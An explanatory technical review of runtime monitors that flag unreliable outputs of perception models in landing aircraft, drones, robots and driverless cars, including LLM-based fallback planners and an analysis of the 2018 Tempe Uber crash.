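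One objection to rejecting unfamiliar inputs is that nobody can say exactly where unfamiliarity begins. Brightening a set of test images in three steps reduced a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Every image from the first step differs from its original, but a detector that rejected them all would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

The other objection would hold even with a clear boundary, because unfamiliar inputs and errors differ. To measure how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect unfamiliarity detector by looking up which images were abnormal. They paired each of three image collections with nine abnormal sets and used two networks, which made 54 tests. The abnormal sets contained objects the model had no label for, images with altered brightness or sharpness, or adversarial attacks.

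The perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the model's errors even in tests with objects without a label, where it should do best. The errors it missed there were all on familiar images. In the other tests, it missed more of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

The 7% probably understates the problem, because it depends on how many of the test images are unfamiliar. Suppose a model errs on 6% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. A detector that perfectly separates the two catches 94% of the errors if half the inputs are unfamiliar, but only 14% if 1 in 100 is. An aircraft on a routine approach is much closer to the second case.

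The choice of test also changed which detector looked best. Guérin and colleagues compared six real detectors, and the one that caught the most model errors did not catch the most unfamiliar images. They recommend grading detectors on how well they catch those errors, with unfamiliar images included in the test.

They also recommend excluding inputs the model gets wrong from the examples used to teach a detector what is normal. One network got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. Leaving out such images raised the average share of errors caught by a simple detector from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that were correct barely changed. The gain is small, but the change adds no computation while the system is running.

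### Safety gained, hazard left and availability lost

Much the same team, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, defined three measures for this kind of grading. Each outcome gets a safety score, S, and a mission score, M, which reflects how well the system is doing its job. Averaged over all inputs:

- safety gain = S with the detector − S without it
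- residual hazard = S with a perfect model − S with the detector
- availability cost = M without the detector − M with it.

In the simplest version, S is 0 if a wrong answer gets through and 1 otherwise, while M is 0 if the detector rejects a right answer and 1 otherwise. The measures then become shares of all inputs. Here are 1,000 invented landing frames, checked by a perfect unfamiliarity detector:

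| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, so accepted | 840 | 40 |
| Unfamiliar, so rejected | 60 | 60 |

The detector catches 60 of the model's 100 errors, a detection rate of 60%, and rejects 60 of its 900 correct answers, a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. Over all 1,000 inputs, the safety gain is 0.06, the residual hazard is 0.04 and the availability cost is 0.06. The safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate, 0.10. The detector's AUC for unfamiliar images would be a perfect 1, even though it misses 40% of the errors.

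Counting frames can still be misleading, because the consequences depend on what the system does after an alarm. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car approaching a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars, with smoke, sun flare and other disturbances in the images. Their detector flagged low contrast and bounding boxes that appeared suddenly, and any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. Measured by frame, the safety gain was 0.187 and the availability cost was only 0.065. Without the detector, collisions happened in 15% of runs. The detector prevented half of them, but the car lost 80% of its driving time because one false alarm was enough to end a 220-frame run.

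For a drone making an emergency landing, false alarms also reduced safety. If the detector rejects a good landing site and there is no other, the drone stops its motors and parachutes down wherever it is. The detector's safety gain was 0.805 when graded on individual sites, but only 0.108 when graded on where the drone would actually land.

### The landing experiment

Dario and colleagues used LARD, a collection of landing images generated with Google Earth Studio. They kept only the 7,868 of its 12,212 training images (64%) that were taken from inside the approach cone. Images of the same runway look very alike, so they put all images of each runway in the same set. They trained on 6,410 images of 22 runways, validated on 1,458 images of five others, and tested on 2,212 images of another 79.

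The runway model was YOLOv5-n, a small network suited to real-time use. A box counted as correct only if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 70%, rather than the usual 50%. An image counted as an error if the model missed the runway or drew a false box.

They built a simple detector of each kind:

- The conditions check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the six limits. A real aircraft would get these from satellite and inertial sensors. The check could not cover weather, because LARD does not record it.
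- The familiarity check measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are). It raises an alarm if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images, for example in the outermost 1%.
- The model-scope check uses the activity in the network's last layer before the output. It groups the patterns from correct training detections and stores the lowest and highest values in each group. It raises an alarm if a new detection fits none of these ranges.

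Without a detector, the model made errors on 20.2% of the test images. The table converts the study's results into shares of the model's errors and of its good predictions:

| Checks in use | Errors removed | Good predictions discarded | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Familiarity | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
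| Conditions and familiarity | 37% | 34% | 19.5% |
| Conditions and model scope | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| Familiarity and model scope | 35% | 25% | 18.0% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

All three together had a safety gain of 0.097, a residual hazard of 0.105 and an availability cost of 0.311. This means they removed about 215 of 447 errors but also discarded about 688 good predictions.

Together, the three checks removed few errors for the number of images they rejected. They rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have removed about 41% of the errors. The conditions check rejected 20.5% of the images and removed 23% of the errors, and the familiarity check rejected 19% and removed 20%, so neither was clearly better than chance. The model-scope check was clearly better than chance, removing 20% of the errors while rejecting under 11% of the images.

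Dario and colleagues conclude that the checks complement each other, because the combined gain nearly equals the sum of the separate gains. But three unrelated detectors with these detection rates would together catch about 51% of the errors, even if each picked images at random. Adding the familiarity check to the other two raised the share of good predictions discarded from 25% to 39% without lowering the error rate among accepted images. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the system is still available too little of the time for safety-critical use.

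The conditions check is partly justified because it is meant to keep the system within its specification, whether or not the model would work outside it. The model did only slightly worse outside the cone, where it erred on about 22% of images, compared with just under 20% inside. About a fifth of the test images came from outside the cone, but an aircraft on a normal approach should seldom be there, so the check would probably reject far fewer images in service. Its rules are also simple enough for engineers to verify, which matters for certification.

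### When unfamiliarity is a useful warning

Grading a detector on a model's errors requires examples of those errors, and nobody can collect every kind in advance. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) make the broader point in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that the inputs a model will meet in real-world use are not known beforehand. Ferreira and colleagues, whose survey shares several authors with Guérin's paper, accept the case for grading on errors but still want a detector's tests to include every threat from the safety analysis.

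A second experiment by Dario and colleagues supports this reply. They added fog, noise, blur or extra brightness to the test images at three strengths. The recorded positions stayed the same, so the conditions check could not help. The table gives five of the fifteen results, again converted into shares:

| Alteration | Model's error rate | Familiarity: errors removed | Familiarity: good predictions discarded | Model scope: errors removed | Model scope: good predictions discarded |
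|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% | Nearly 100% | 12% | 17% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

The familiarity check caught almost every error in heavy fog and noise by rejecting almost every image. That is reasonable in heavy noise, where the model was wrong four times out of five, but in heavy fog the model was right on 71% of the images, so most of the rejected predictions were correct. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. The specification also excludes fog, so an aircraft should not rely on the system there anyway. LARD had no data for a weather rule, so the familiarity check in effect served as one.

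The model-scope check missed most of these errors. In heavy noise, it rejected a larger share of the good predictions than of the bad ones. One likely reason is that it examines the activity behind each box the model draws, and there may be no box if noise hides the runway completely.

Neither check worked well on medium frosted-glass blur, and together they caught only 29% of the errors. A familiarity check can detect only the differences it measures, and four simple statistics miss many of the ways images can differ. More elaborate checks also have gaps. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 methods on medical and industrial images and found that most were worse at detecting foreign marks when the marks looked unlike the features the model had learned to use. With a model that classifies reddish skin lesions, one common method had an AUC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. Recolouring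 the same marks confirmed that colour caused the difference.

### Predicting that a model has missed a person

A missed runway leaves no box, and neither does a missed pedestrian. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a detector for such misses that uses a second, more general model. This is DINO, a foundation model, meaning a large network trained on broad data that engineers can reuse for many tasks. DINO learned from images without labels. The detector compares its view of a picture with that of YOLOv8, an object-detection model:

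1. Collect YOLOv8's internal activity at three scales, for small, medium and large objects.
2. Have DINO summarise the same image in 768 numbers.
3. Use trained networks to convert each of these into a list of 64 numbers, a and b.
4. Calculate the cosine of the angle between the lists, and raise an alarm if it is below 0.843.

The cosine is

a · b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, and pass. The lists (3, 4) and (5, 0) give 15/25, or 0.6, and raise an alarm.

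The networks learn from photographs labeled by whether YOLOv8 missed anyone. These labels depend on knowledge of the application, where missing a person, unlike missing a bird, counts as a failure.

In a test of 2,693 photographs, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people. In the images the new detector accepted at a false-alarm rate of 5%, YOLOv8 found 84.5%. Three unfamiliarity detectors raised the figure only to between 65.1% and 65.5%, barely better than rejecting images at random. The new detector's AUC for images with a missed person was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the best of the other three. For ordinary photographs, these results strongly support Guérin and colleagues' argument.

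The improvement came from removing images in which YOLOv8 was likely to miss someone, not from YOLOv8 finding more people. The removed images are probably crowded ones, because missing one of ten people makes the whole image unsafe. Such a strict label could cause almost constant alarms on a busy street, and Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too coarse for some uses.

The comparison also favours their detector, because it was trained on examples of misses and the other three were not. A network trained on the same labels but using only DINO's summary reached 69.1%. One that used both models but replaced the angle with an ordinary trained output reached 83.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from combining the two models, and the angle added little.

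The new detector's advantage shrank on unfamiliar kinds of image. Across six sets, including cartoons, tattoos and bad weather, YOLOv8 found 29.1% of people on average without a detector and 34.2% with the new one. The best unfamiliarity detector reached 32.8%. On sketches, one of the simpler methods reached 34.1%, compared with 29.5% for the new detector, and another was slightly ahead on images of handmade objects. The paper's conclusion gives about 85% for both familiar and new kinds of image, but its results do not support that figure for the new ones. A detector that learns from past errors works best on errors like those it was trained on, which is the main reason to keep a familiarity check as well.

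Running DINO on every image adds a lot of computation, and Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet studied the resulting delay. They also did not test attacks designed to fool both models. A version for runways would need many examples of missed runways, including some from rare conditions.

### What the European regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, set out what it expects of such monitoring in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Its objectives ask the company seeking approval to design a system that can:

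- indicate how much confidence to place in its output, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty
- monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution
- monitor whether its outputs stay within specified performance limits
- monitor whether its confidence stays at the specified level.

The company should also make sure the monitoring results are recorded. The records can help investigators reconstruct an accident, or can show that the inputs in service are drifting from what the designers assumed.

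The second objective covers both the conditions check and the familiarity check. The objectives on outputs and confidence are closer to a model-scope check. None of them sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-alarm rate, so a system could have every kind of monitor on the list and still discard 39% of its good predictions. Whether that is acceptable has to be decided in the safety assessment of the particular aircraft system.

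The guidance also calls for proof that development has covered the whole operational design domain. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) say existing methods struggle to provide this proof when there are many parameters. Dividing each of the landing study's six limits into ten bands gives a million combinations, and 6,410 training images can cover at most 0.64% of them. Torens and Gupta (2025) list further parameters a specification might include, such as lighting, rain, snow and a geofence (a boundary on the map), each of which would multiply the number of combinations again.

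The concept paper is non-binding guidance. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the agency had opened its first formal AI proposal to public comment for three months, as the first of two stages. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA has also published a draft Issue 03 of the concept paper, which covers more AI techniques and a higher level of automation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

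## Robots that pass a flagged input to a slower model or a simpler system

In the runway study, the system discarded every image that raised an alarm, so the three checks together threw away 39% of the model's good predictions. A robot can instead pass flagged inputs to a slower system that clears the harmless ones. But the robot keeps moving while it waits, and by the time the answer arrives, a drone may have flown out of reach of the only field where it could land.

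*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that allows for the time a slower model takes to respond. A fast stage checks about ten times a second whether the scene is unusual. If it is, a large language model such as GPT-4 (a network trained on huge amounts of text) determines whether the scene is dangerous and, if so, which of several prepared recoveries to use. Meanwhile, the planner keeps the robot able to carry out those recoveries.

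### A fast check followed by a slow one

1. Before deployment, the robot records scenes from trips that went well. An object-detection model turns each camera image into a short text, such as "a drone on the ground".
2. An embedding model converts each text, together with a description of the robot and its task, into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The robot stores these vectors.
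3. In operation, the robot converts the current scene in the same way and compares the new vector with the stored ones. It raises an alarm if none of them is close enough.
4. After an alarm, the language model receives the description and a list of the available recoveries. It assesses the objects in the scene one by one, then answers "continue" or names a recovery.

The simplest score for the third step is

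s = − max cos(e_i, e),

where e is the new vector, the maximum is over all the stored vectors e_i, and cos is the cosine that the missed-person detector used. The minus sign makes unusual scenes score higher. To set the threshold, Sinha and colleagues scored each stored scene against all the others and took the value that 95% of the scores did not exceed. About 5% of familiar scenes should therefore raise an alarm.

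### Keeping every recovery within reach

AESOP's planner uses model predictive control. At every time step, it plans the next few seconds and carries out only the first command. Each plan includes a normal route, numbered 0, and one route for each recovery i, which ends in a region R_i where the robot can safely stay.

Let x_k^i be the robot's state k steps along route i, and u_k^i the command it would carry out there. The plan covers T steps, and the language model may take up to K steps to answer. Besides the usual limits on speed and position, the planner has to meet three conditions:

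- Each recovery route ends in its own region: x_{T+1}^i is in R_i.
- The normal route and all the recovery routes begin with the same command: u_0^0 = u_0^i.
- The recovery routes stay identical until the language model's deadline: u_k^i = u_k^j for k = 0 to K and every pair of recoveries i and j.

The second condition prevents the robot's next normal step from making these recoveries impossible. After an alarm, the robot follows the part that all the recovery routes share, so each recovery is still possible when the language model's answer arrives. The planner may drop a recovery during normal operation, but Sinha and colleagues prove that at least one always remains if a valid plan exists at the start. They also prove that the robot reaches the chosen region within T + 1 steps of the alarm. The proof assumes that the planner predicts the robot's motion exactly and that the language model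 never exceeds its deadline.

Suppose a delivery van is travelling at 10 metres a second, with lay-bys 40 and 80 metres ahead, and the language model may take 4.3 seconds. At a constant speed, the van would travel 43 metres in that time and miss the first lay-by, so the shared part of the plan has to include some braking. At 4 metres per second squared, the van slows to 5 metres a second in 1.25 seconds and then holds that speed. After 4.3 seconds, it has travelled about 25 metres. The first lay-by is still 15 metres ahead, and the van needs only 3 metres to stop. If it stays at 5 metres a second, it can stop at the second lay-by 16 seconds after the alarm, so the plan has to cover at least 16 seconds.

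A robot has to move more slowly while it waits for a slower model. If the model took 18.9 seconds to answer, the van would have to average about 2 metres a second, little more than walking pace, to keep the first lay-by available.

Sinha and colleagues tested the AESOP planner in 500 simulated drone flights, with a dangerous event at a random moment and an assumed delay of up to 1.5 seconds in the language model's answer. In every flight, AESOP reached the recovery region that the language model chose. A planner that kept recovery routes ready but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that looked for a route only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%. AESOP's 100% follows from the proof, so the two lower figures are more informative, because they show how often the delay makes recovery impossible when a planner doesn't account for it.

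### How accurate the two stages were

The largest accuracy test used 18,400 written scenes for an imagined flying taxi. The fast stage used MPNet, an embedding model small enough to run on the robot, and classified 93% of scenes correctly as normal or unusual. GPT-4 classified 75% correctly when it answered at once and 86% when it reasoned step by step. The comparison favours the fast stage because its stored scenes covered nearly every kind of normal object in the test, and GPT-4 had no such record.

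Sinha and colleagues also used simulated drives past things that have confused real driverless cars, such as a stop sign on a billboard and a truck carrying traffic lights. After the researchers corrected the object-detection model's mistakes, the fast stage detected 95% of these scenes with a 5% false-alarm rate, using a larger embedding model, Mistral. With the uncorrected descriptions, accuracy was at best 70%. On routes missing from the stored experience, the false-alarm rate rose to 19% even with corrected descriptions. A version that skipped the text and compared images directly flagged 57% of normal scenes on those routes, because a new street looks different even when nothing is wrong.

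The slow stage had to separate dangerous scenes from unusual but harmless ones for the flying taxi:

| Language model | Dangerous scenes caught | Harmless scenes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, immediate answer | 97% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 89% | 10% |

On the computer the team used for a real drone, describing a scene and converting the description with MPNet took 0.05 seconds. Step-by-step reasoning over the internet took an average of 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4. The most accurate set-up therefore did not have the short delays. The real drone used GPT-3.5, and the 1.5-second delay in the simulation came from another team's measurements of GPT-4 with a conversational prompt. Both models are now long out of date, and a newer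 one might be more accurate in the same time.

The real drone's task was to land on a red box. When another drone occupied the red box, the real drone diverted to a blue box, and when both boxes were occupied, it flew to a holding zone. In another flight, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the fast stage. The drone slowed, GPT-3.5 classified the keyboard as harmless, and the drone sped up again towards the red box. The drone flew at no more than 1 metre a second, and the flights were demonstrations, so they give no error rate.

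### Why the second stage reduces needless recoveries

Like the familiarity check on runway images, the fast stage cannot tell harmless novelty from danger, and most unusual scenes are as harmless as the keyboard. Imagine 1,000 scenes, of which 900 are ordinary, 90 are unusual but harmless and 10 are dangerous. Suppose the fast stage flags 5% of the ordinary scenes and 95% of the others, as in the driving test, and the slow stage has the error rates of GPT-4 reasoning step by step:

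| | Scenes | Flagged by the fast stage | Sent to a recovery by the slow stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 45 | 4.5 |
| Unusual but harmless | 90 | 85.5 | 8.6 |
| Dangerous | 10 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

If every alarm triggered a recovery, about 130 out of 140 recoveries would be needless. The slow stage reduces this to about 13 out of 22, but it also makes the system miss one more of the ten dangerous scenes.

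Each of the 140 alarms still makes the robot slow down and wait. At ten checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% averages one false alarm every two seconds, which is shorter than the drone's 4.3-second deadline. Even if the false alarms cluster, a robot with this threshold could spend much of its time waiting. Sinha and colleagues suggest having the fast stage learn from the slow stage's classifications, so that a harmless object does not trigger another query. However, if the slow stage misclassified a hazard as harmless even once, the fast stage could stop flagging that hazard.

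### Wrong, late and outdated answers

The planning conditions guarantee that the robot can carry out the language model's choice, but not that the choice is correct. GPT-4 judged 11% of the dangerous scenes safe, and in those cases the robot would have resumed its normal route. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of recovery also needs more study.

Answers can also come too late. The team sent 500 trial queries to GPT-3.5 and set the drone's deadline at 4.3 seconds because 95% of the answers arrived by then, so the guarantee does not hold for the other 5%. No answer was late during the flights, but there were few flights, and the team did not specify what the robot should do if an answer missed the deadline. The simplest rule would be to start one fixed recovery at the deadline.

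The scene may change while the drone waits for the language model's answer. The model uses a description from the moment of the alarm, and the published algorithm does not run the fast check again until the answer arrives. If another drone landed on the blue box two seconds after the alarm, the model could still choose that box. Repeating the fast check during the wait, and once more before landing, would help.

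Sinha and colleagues did not test attacks. Both stages of the drone's system get their description of the scene from the same object-detection model, so a pattern that hides an object from that model would hide it from both stages.

### Doing the slow reasoning in advance

Another way to deal with the delay is to query the large models before anything goes wrong, as Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) did with FORTRESS, a successor system described in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*. During normal operation, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) marks possible places to stop, such as empty flat roofs. Another large model lists possible dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". After an alarm, an embedding model flags nearby places whose descriptions are unusually close in meaning to one of those dangers,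 and a planner finds a route that avoids them. The check can distinguish an empty ladder from one with a person on it, which a robot should not bump into.

The team measured these times on a drone:

| Step | When it runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Find places to stop | Before an alarm | 5.8 s |
| List possible dangers | Before an alarm | 3.7–15.7 s, depending on the model |
| Set the thresholds | Before an alarm | 3.9–5.4 s |
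| Check descriptions for danger | After an alarm | 0.011 s |
| Plan the route | After an alarm | 1.3 s |

Ganai and colleagues describe the last two steps as instantaneous, but a drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 13 metres in 1.3 seconds.

Working in advance did not make the system less accurate. On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best version of the check had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe scenes) of 90%. The best large model that reasoned about each scene on the spot reached 87%. The choice of embedding model made a bigger difference. The one that scored highest on descriptions of boats, at 97%, scored only 73% on the robot's data.

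FORTRESS also addresses a weakness of AESOP, whose recovery routes can pass through dangerous areas on the way to a safe one. But FORTRESS treats each danger as a fixed circle, which does not suit a spreading fire or a moving crowd. Engineers also still have to specify the general kinds of places where the robot may stop.

### Vision-language models on boats, in cars and on robot arms

In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) used vision-language models on a boat, which has more time to respond than a drone. The models choose a cautious manoeuvre for the five-metre research vessel until a remote operator takes over. The software draws up to 15 numbered routes over open water on the camera image, and the model picks either one of them or the option to hold position. The boat also holds its position if the answer is invalid or doesn't arrive in time.

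The team tested the models on 40 harbour scenes with fires, warning signs, people in the water or flags that mean divers are below. Another language model compared each answer with a human description and scored it from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in 5.7 seconds. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored only slightly higher, at 0.87, and took 59 seconds, about ten times as long.

Choosing a route was harder than describing the scene. The best model picked a route that most human raters found acceptable in 68% of the scenes, compared with 45% for always holding position and 50% for always steering to starboard, but with only 40 scenes the margins of error overlap. The diver flag was the hardest case. Nearly two thirds of the answers about it fell in the worst quarter of all answers, often because the model mistook the flag for an ordinary buoy or did not notice it. Such errors could make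 the fallback more dangerous than holding position, because it could steer over a diver.

In five live runs, a person triggered the alarm by hand and the model took about 30 seconds to respond. The boat would travel 31 metres in that time at its normal speed of 2 knots. Christensen and colleagues tested the automatic alarm separately, and it caught all 10 artificial hazards and wrongly flagged about 4% of 100 normal images. Ten hazards are too few to rule out a true detection rate of around 70%. The automatic alarm needs a vision-language model to describe each image, so it can make only one check every one or two seconds.

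In a car, even a few seconds is usually too long to wait. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) cut the running time of a 7-billion-parameter model from about 25 seconds to half a second, mainly by storing its parameters less precisely and using a faster method of calculation. The model is meant to run once or twice a second beside the driving software and hand control to a fail-safe system if it finds something wrong. They argue that half a second is acceptable because the hazards it is meant to detect develop over seconds. That may be true of a ball lying in the road, but there is less time to react to a child running after it.

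Accuracy was a bigger problem than speed. With one method of compressing its parameters, the model caught 47% of damaged roads in still photographs, and 83% of its alarms were correct. With the same method, it caught only 10.6% of hazards on video. The half-second figure comes from a different compression method, so the fastest version may miss more or fewer hazards than this. Engineers therefore have to measure accuracy again after every change made for speed.

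*Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) reports that a vision-language model gives unreliable results when simply asked whether a driving scene is abnormal. Its method, SAVANT, first has the model describe the street, the infrastructure, the movable objects and the surroundings separately, then asks for a verdict based on those descriptions and the image. Describing the scene first may make the model's verdicts more reliable, but it requires generating more text, which normally takes longer.

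A vision-language model can also run alongside a fast detector rather than after it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) pairs one with a temporal-consistency detector that caught 99% of the failures in which a robot moved erratically. The vision-language model looks for failures in which the robot moves smoothly but makes no progress. Together they caught every failure, but false alarms rose to 13%, since either part can raise an alarm and the system therefore produces the false alarms of both. AESOP starts a recovery only when both of its stages agree, which can reduce false alarms but lead to more missed failures.

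For a narrow task, a small specialised detector may be enough. *ReAP* (2026) describes one for robot arms that takes under 10 milliseconds per check on a data-centre processor and had a balanced accuracy of 74% in one setting and 84% in another. It outperformed RoboMeter, a larger vision-based monitor, in both settings.

### Handing over to a simpler system

The second system can be simpler than the first. In the older Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally operates the vehicle while a simple, verified controller stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the vehicle gets too close to a safety limit. The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still prevent an accident, so the monitor has to predict what the vehicle could do next. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a version that calculates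 which states a vehicle with a learned controller could soon reach, and switches if any of them is unsafe. AESOP's planning conditions serve a similar purpose for several recoveries at once.

Simplex lets engineers use a learned controller without proving that it is always safe, but it protects only against the dangers that its monitor checks for. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated cars whose route planner gave faulty commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, and the cars completed 44% of their missions, the same as with no monitor. With a monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed, they completed 73%. This doesn't mean the Simplex monitor failed at its own job, because it wasn't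 designed to judge routes.

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, apply the pattern to perception. Their design has two monitors:

- The function monitor compares the objects reported by several learned models, using different sensors, within a safety zone around the car. The zone's size depends on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. Models that disagree with the majority lose their say in the final result.
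- The anomaly monitor looks for scenes unlike the training data, using methods such as an autoencoder. If it finds one, the car switches from the learned models to a deterministic path, which follows fixed rules and always gives the same output for the same input.

The deterministic path groups nearby laser points into clusters and compares their shapes with simple templates, a rectangle for a vehicle and a cylinder for a pedestrian. It needs no training data, so it does not fail on unfamiliar objects in the way a learned model might, and engineers can inspect every rule. It should still provide some obstacle detection while the car drives slowly or comes to a controlled stop. But laser points alone do not show the colour of a traffic light, and a post can have much the same shape as a person. Someone lying in the road does not fit an upright cylinder, though the points would still mark an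 obstacle. The path is also vulnerable to laser attacks that add false points to a scan or erase real ones.

The team tested the monitors in a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they stuck a poster of a car on a box. The camera model labelled it a truck, while the laser model gave it no label, so the function monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop. The monitor could detect the disagreement, but it couldn't determine which model was right because two models can't form a majority. Stopping was reasonable either way, since the box was a real obstacle.

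In the other test, a person lay in the car's path. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, the car made an emergency stop, and the system recorded the scene. After the team retrained the perception model on the recording, the model recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm, so the car would have to rely on its ordinary driving software to stop. The test after retraining used the same scene, so it does not show whether the model would recognise someone lying in a different position or place.

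AESOP can clear a harmless new scene within seconds, but the cage has no second stage that could do so. Aslam and colleagues give the example of a cyclist doing a wheelie, which would switch the car to the simpler, deterministic path every time until engineers had retrained the model. The tests measured neither monitor's false-alarm rate, so it is unknown how much driving this would disrupt. Both tests ended in an emergency stop, and the team has not yet tested the switch to that path.

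## Driverless cars on public roads: the 2018 Tempe crash and robotaxis that stop for help

An emergency stop does little harm in a car park, but on a public road it can block traffic or cause a rear-end crash. In 2018, a driverless car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software suppressed hard braking to avoid false alarms. Waymo's robotaxis (driverless taxis) can stop or contact a person for advice when a situation is unclear. They blocked streets in San Francisco in December 2025 and November 2026, and they have also kept driving when they should have stopped.

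### The last six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 44 miles an hour along a lit road, with one operator in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

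The system used a laser scanner, eight radars and eleven cameras to sort objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other". It then predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in traffic. If an object's label changed, the software treated it as new and stopped using its earlier positions. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and assumed they would stay where they were.

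| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from the laser scanner) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
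| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar first detected the woman when the car was about 107 metres away, but the software failed to work out that she was crossing. When it had labelled her a "vehicle" or "bicycle" for long enough to build up some history, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, because vehicles and bicycles usually do.

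The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted her crossing only from her observed movement, and only if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

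### What a consistency check could have flagged

A model assertion that counted label changes could have raised an early alarm. The label had changed twice by 4.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 80 metres away. Braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, about a third of the system's limit, would have stopped the car in that distance. A stricter rule that triggered only when the label became "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact, would have left about 48 metres. A full stop within the system's limits took about 42 metres, so there would have been almost no time to spare.

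It's impossible to say how many false alarms such a rule would have caused, because the NTSB report gives no count of label changes on uneventful drives. The first change came when the laser scanner's label replaced the radar's, which may happen often with harmless objects, and Uber's cars had covered this route about 50,000 times. The rule would have been practical only with a mild response, such as easing off the accelerator.

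Her movement was probably better evidence than the label changes. The software kept predicting that she would stay still while she was moving. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 5 metres between 5.2 and 1.5 seconds before impact. A check that compared each predicted position with the next measured one, as the innovation test does for satellite signals, could have detected the mismatch. But it would have had to link her positions across label changes, and the path predictor had discarded those links.

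A check on camera images alone would have had much less time. The woman becomes visible in the recording from the driving system's forward camera only about two seconds before impact. A detector like PercepGuard, which needs several frames, might have raised an alarm too late for the car to stop.

These checks could have shown that the software's current interpretation of her was unreliable, which was reason enough to slow down while the car was still 80 metres away. None of them would have identified her as a pedestrian or shown exactly where she was going.

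### One second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it began "action suppression": it held back from braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it added this delay because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

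If the hazard was still there after one second, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed, provided that this could prevent the crash. If a crash was unavoidable within those limits, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, even though braking hard could have made the crash less severe.

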